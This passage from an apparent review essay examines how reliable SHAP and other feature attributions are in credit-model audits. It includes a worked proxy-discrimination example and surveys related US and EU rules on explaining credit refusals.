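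The experiments probably understate what a careful analyst could learn. Bilodeau and colleagues used only the sign and size of a feature's score to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output. In a linear model, the SHAP score is $\beta(x-\mu)$, which has the wrong sign whenever $x$ is below the average $\mu$. An analyst who knew $\mu$ could divide by $x-\mu$ and recover $\beta$ exactly. But people reading a chart of SHAP scores seldom do this division, so the test reflects common practice.

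They also state an average-case result for the simple models $ax^n-x$, where $a$ is random and normally distributed. They claim that at $x=1$, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope for at least a quarter of these models. The stated conditions do not guarantee this. If $n=2$ and every background value is 0.75, the signs differ for only about 2.5% of models. The result does hold when the background values average zero.

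The most important consequence for audits is that a score at or near zero does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. An auditor who clears a model because race or postcode has a low score makes the same inference. A stability check cannot detect the error, since model C's score would be zero on every run.

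*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem assumes complicated functions. The paper proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups of features instead. That could help when several features carry the same information, but an auditor would still have to specify what the group's score is supposed to predict.

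### Explanations from an opposing party

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish engineers debugging their own model from a lender explaining a refusal to an applicant who might sue. The engineers want an accurate explanation, while the lender has an interest in one that is hard to contest.

Even an honest lender can choose among many defensible explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit dataset, each describing a change that would have reversed the decision. Fewer than half of those that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for logistic regression. A party that controls the model or the reference data can produce misleadingly benign attributions. A stability check by the same party offers little protection, because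 a misleading attribution can be perfectly repeatable.

Bordt and colleagues argue that having an outside examiner check the lender's explanations does not make them useful. The examiner has to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and an examiner who can query the model can test its decisions directly, without the explanations.

This is convincing for explanations that the lender supplies, but less so for attributions that the examiner computes. Bordt and colleagues accept that the examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms, as long as the examiner designs and runs them. Their conclusion also leaves out applicants, who can't query the model. If a notice cites two missed payments, an applicant who never missed one can dispute the record, even if missed payments weren't the main reason for the decision.

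Applicants might try to check explanations by pooling them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who sees only a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the case, so checking it requires other cases from the same region.

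Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest such region. They prove that the number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. If a region contains one applicant in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 includes about ten applicants from it. In high dimensions the regions can be far smaller. For one constructed dataset with $d$ features, any linear explanation of a certain point either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 16 features, as in German Credit, that share is about one person in 14 million.

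The constructed dataset does not show that regions are this small in real credit data. The analysis excludes SHAP, because a SHAP explanation does not specify a region or a rule, and covers gradients and LIME only if one reads them as local linear rules. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can place them inside the region, which a group of rejected applicants can't do. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing explanations in complex settings requires a third party with more access to the model.

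The access an auditor needs depends on the aim of the audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) finds that access, data and compute can partly replace one another, but that access matters much more when the auditor wants to detect manipulation. It recommends that rules specify all three for each type of audit.

### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Attributions are easiest to defend when auditors use them only to suggest where a problem might be, then test directly whether it is there. Bordt and colleagues themselves consider these methods useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where everyone involved wants the right answer.

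An auditor running a direct test has to know what to change, and attributions can suggest where to start. A model with 278 features has 38,503 pairs of features an auditor could test, and an X-ray can contain a mark that nobody thought to look for. A saliency map covers the whole image, and if it highlights a hospital's label, that is enough reason to cover the label and see whether the prediction changes.

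Instability does less harm when an auditor uses attributions to choose which features to test. The auditor can run an unstable explainer several times and test every feature that ranks near the top in any run. For applicant 187, five SHAP runs put six features in the top three at least once. Testing six features instead of three would take little extra work, and the auditor would not have to decide which run was right.

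Missed problems are more serious than false alarms. Suppose a model has three harmful proxies among 300 features, and each independently has an 80% chance of appearing in the auditor's list of 20. Direct tests would clear the harmless features on the list, but the list would omit at least one proxy in 49% of audits. Auditors can therefore use attributions to start investigating a model, but finding no harmful features on the list doesn't show that the model has none.

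Direct tests have a drawback too, because they can require many queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many an auditor needs to test whether a model responds to a watermark that covers ten pixels. If the model's output changes no faster than its input, an auditor can use roughly 20,000 random queries to detect a 1% change in the output with a probability of about 90% and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

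### One proxy audit, done both ways

Suppose half of a lender's applicants belong to a protected group. The lender's model does not receive group membership as an input. It gives applicants 1 point for each missed payment and 1 point for living in a flagged neighbourhood, and refuses anyone with 2 points or more. In both groups, and in every neighbourhood, 50% of applicants have missed no payments, 30% have missed one and 20% have missed two. In the protected group, 80% live in flagged neighbourhoods, compared with 20% of other applicants.

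An auditor computes exact SHAP scores for the number of points, with all applicants as the background. Group membership scores zero because it is not an input. The average absolute score is 0.70 for missed payments and 0.50 for the neighbourhood, and both are the same on every run. One auditor might report that missed payments are the main factor and pass the model, while another might object that the neighbourhood score tracks group membership. The scores do not show how many refusals depend on the neighbourhood.

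The scores for individual applicants don't show this either. The table covers people in flagged neighbourhoods.

| Missed payments | Decision | SHAP score of payments | SHAP score of neighbourhood | Decision if the neighbourhood were not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Approved | −0.7 | 0.5 | Approved |
| 1 | Refused | 0.3 | 0.5 | Approved |
| 2 | Refused | 1.3 | 0.5 | Refused |

The neighbourhood has the same score in every row but changes the decision only for applicants with one missed payment.

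An auditor who tests the model directly first compares refusal rates, which are 44% in the protected group and 26% among other applicants. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap of 18 percentage points has a margin of error of about 4 points. The auditor then resubmits every application without the neighbourhood flag. The refusal rate falls to 20% in both groups, so the flag accounts for the entire gap and for more than half of the refusals in the protected group.

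*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) offers a way to examine single refusals using sufficient explanations, which are sets of feature values that guarantee a decision whatever the other features are. A decision counts as biased if every sufficient explanation includes a protected attribute, and the paper extends this definition to proxies. For an applicant with two missed payments, the payments alone guarantee refusal. A single missed payment guarantees refusal only in combination with the flag, so the definition picks out the same applicants as the resubmission test. Applying the definition requires a proof that covers all possible inputs, which is easy for this model but harder for a large one.

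Of the direct tests, computing refusal rates requires only decisions and group membership, while resubmission requires permission to query the model. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also considers auditors who see the model's scores, which contain more information than the decisions. Here the two groups' average scores are 1.5 and 0.9 points. That gap is only indirect evidence about refusals, because it would be the same even if the lender set its cutoff high enough to refuse nobody.

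A gap in refusal rates alone doesn't prove discrimination. If the protected group had missed more payments, part of the gap would have remained after the auditor removed the flag, and someone would have had to judge whether payment history was a legitimate reason. The results also apply only to the model tested, so the auditor would have to repeat the tests on the next model the lender trains.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss a proxy that an attribution reveals. Suppose the model adds 1 point if the applicant's neighbourhood, former school or both are flagged, and it refuses an applicant with both flags and one missed payment. Removing either flag alone doesn't change the decision. SHAP gives each flag a score of ½ when the baseline is an applicant with neither flag. Those scores would give an auditor reason to remove both flags together, which would turn the refusal into an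 approval.

### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to opaque models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The bureau did not accept a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give precise reasons, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *CFPB Circular 2022-03*.

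The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The statute and the regulation did not change, and Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) notes that state and federal enforcement and private lawsuits continue. A second circular, CFPB (2023), addressed lenders who pick reasons from the bureau's sample forms even when those reasons are inaccurate. Lenders who want to cite it should first check its status, for instance in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026.

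The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. A lender with a scoring system may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. These two averages resemble choices of background data in SHAP, and they can produce different main reasons for the same refusal. The commentary therefore leaves lenders some of the discretion that makes attributions ambiguous.

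Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals, to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. Bordt and colleagues read the European Commission's 2021 draft of this article as a duty of transparency, not a general duty to explain. The adopted Act added Article 86, which gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 obliges developers to disclose unstable attributions as a known risk, but this is their own interpretation.

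An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These duties include Article 13, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so applicants who want to use Article 86 before December 2027 would need to check whether the postponement covers it.

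Financial supervisors have discussed the problem but have not settled it. The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, examined the limits of SHAP and LIME in *Managing explanations* (2025), a discussion paper that does not bind banks.

None of these texts requires SHAP, LIME or a stability test. A lender that uses SHAP to write refusal notices does so by choice and remains responsible for the accuracy of the reasons it gives.
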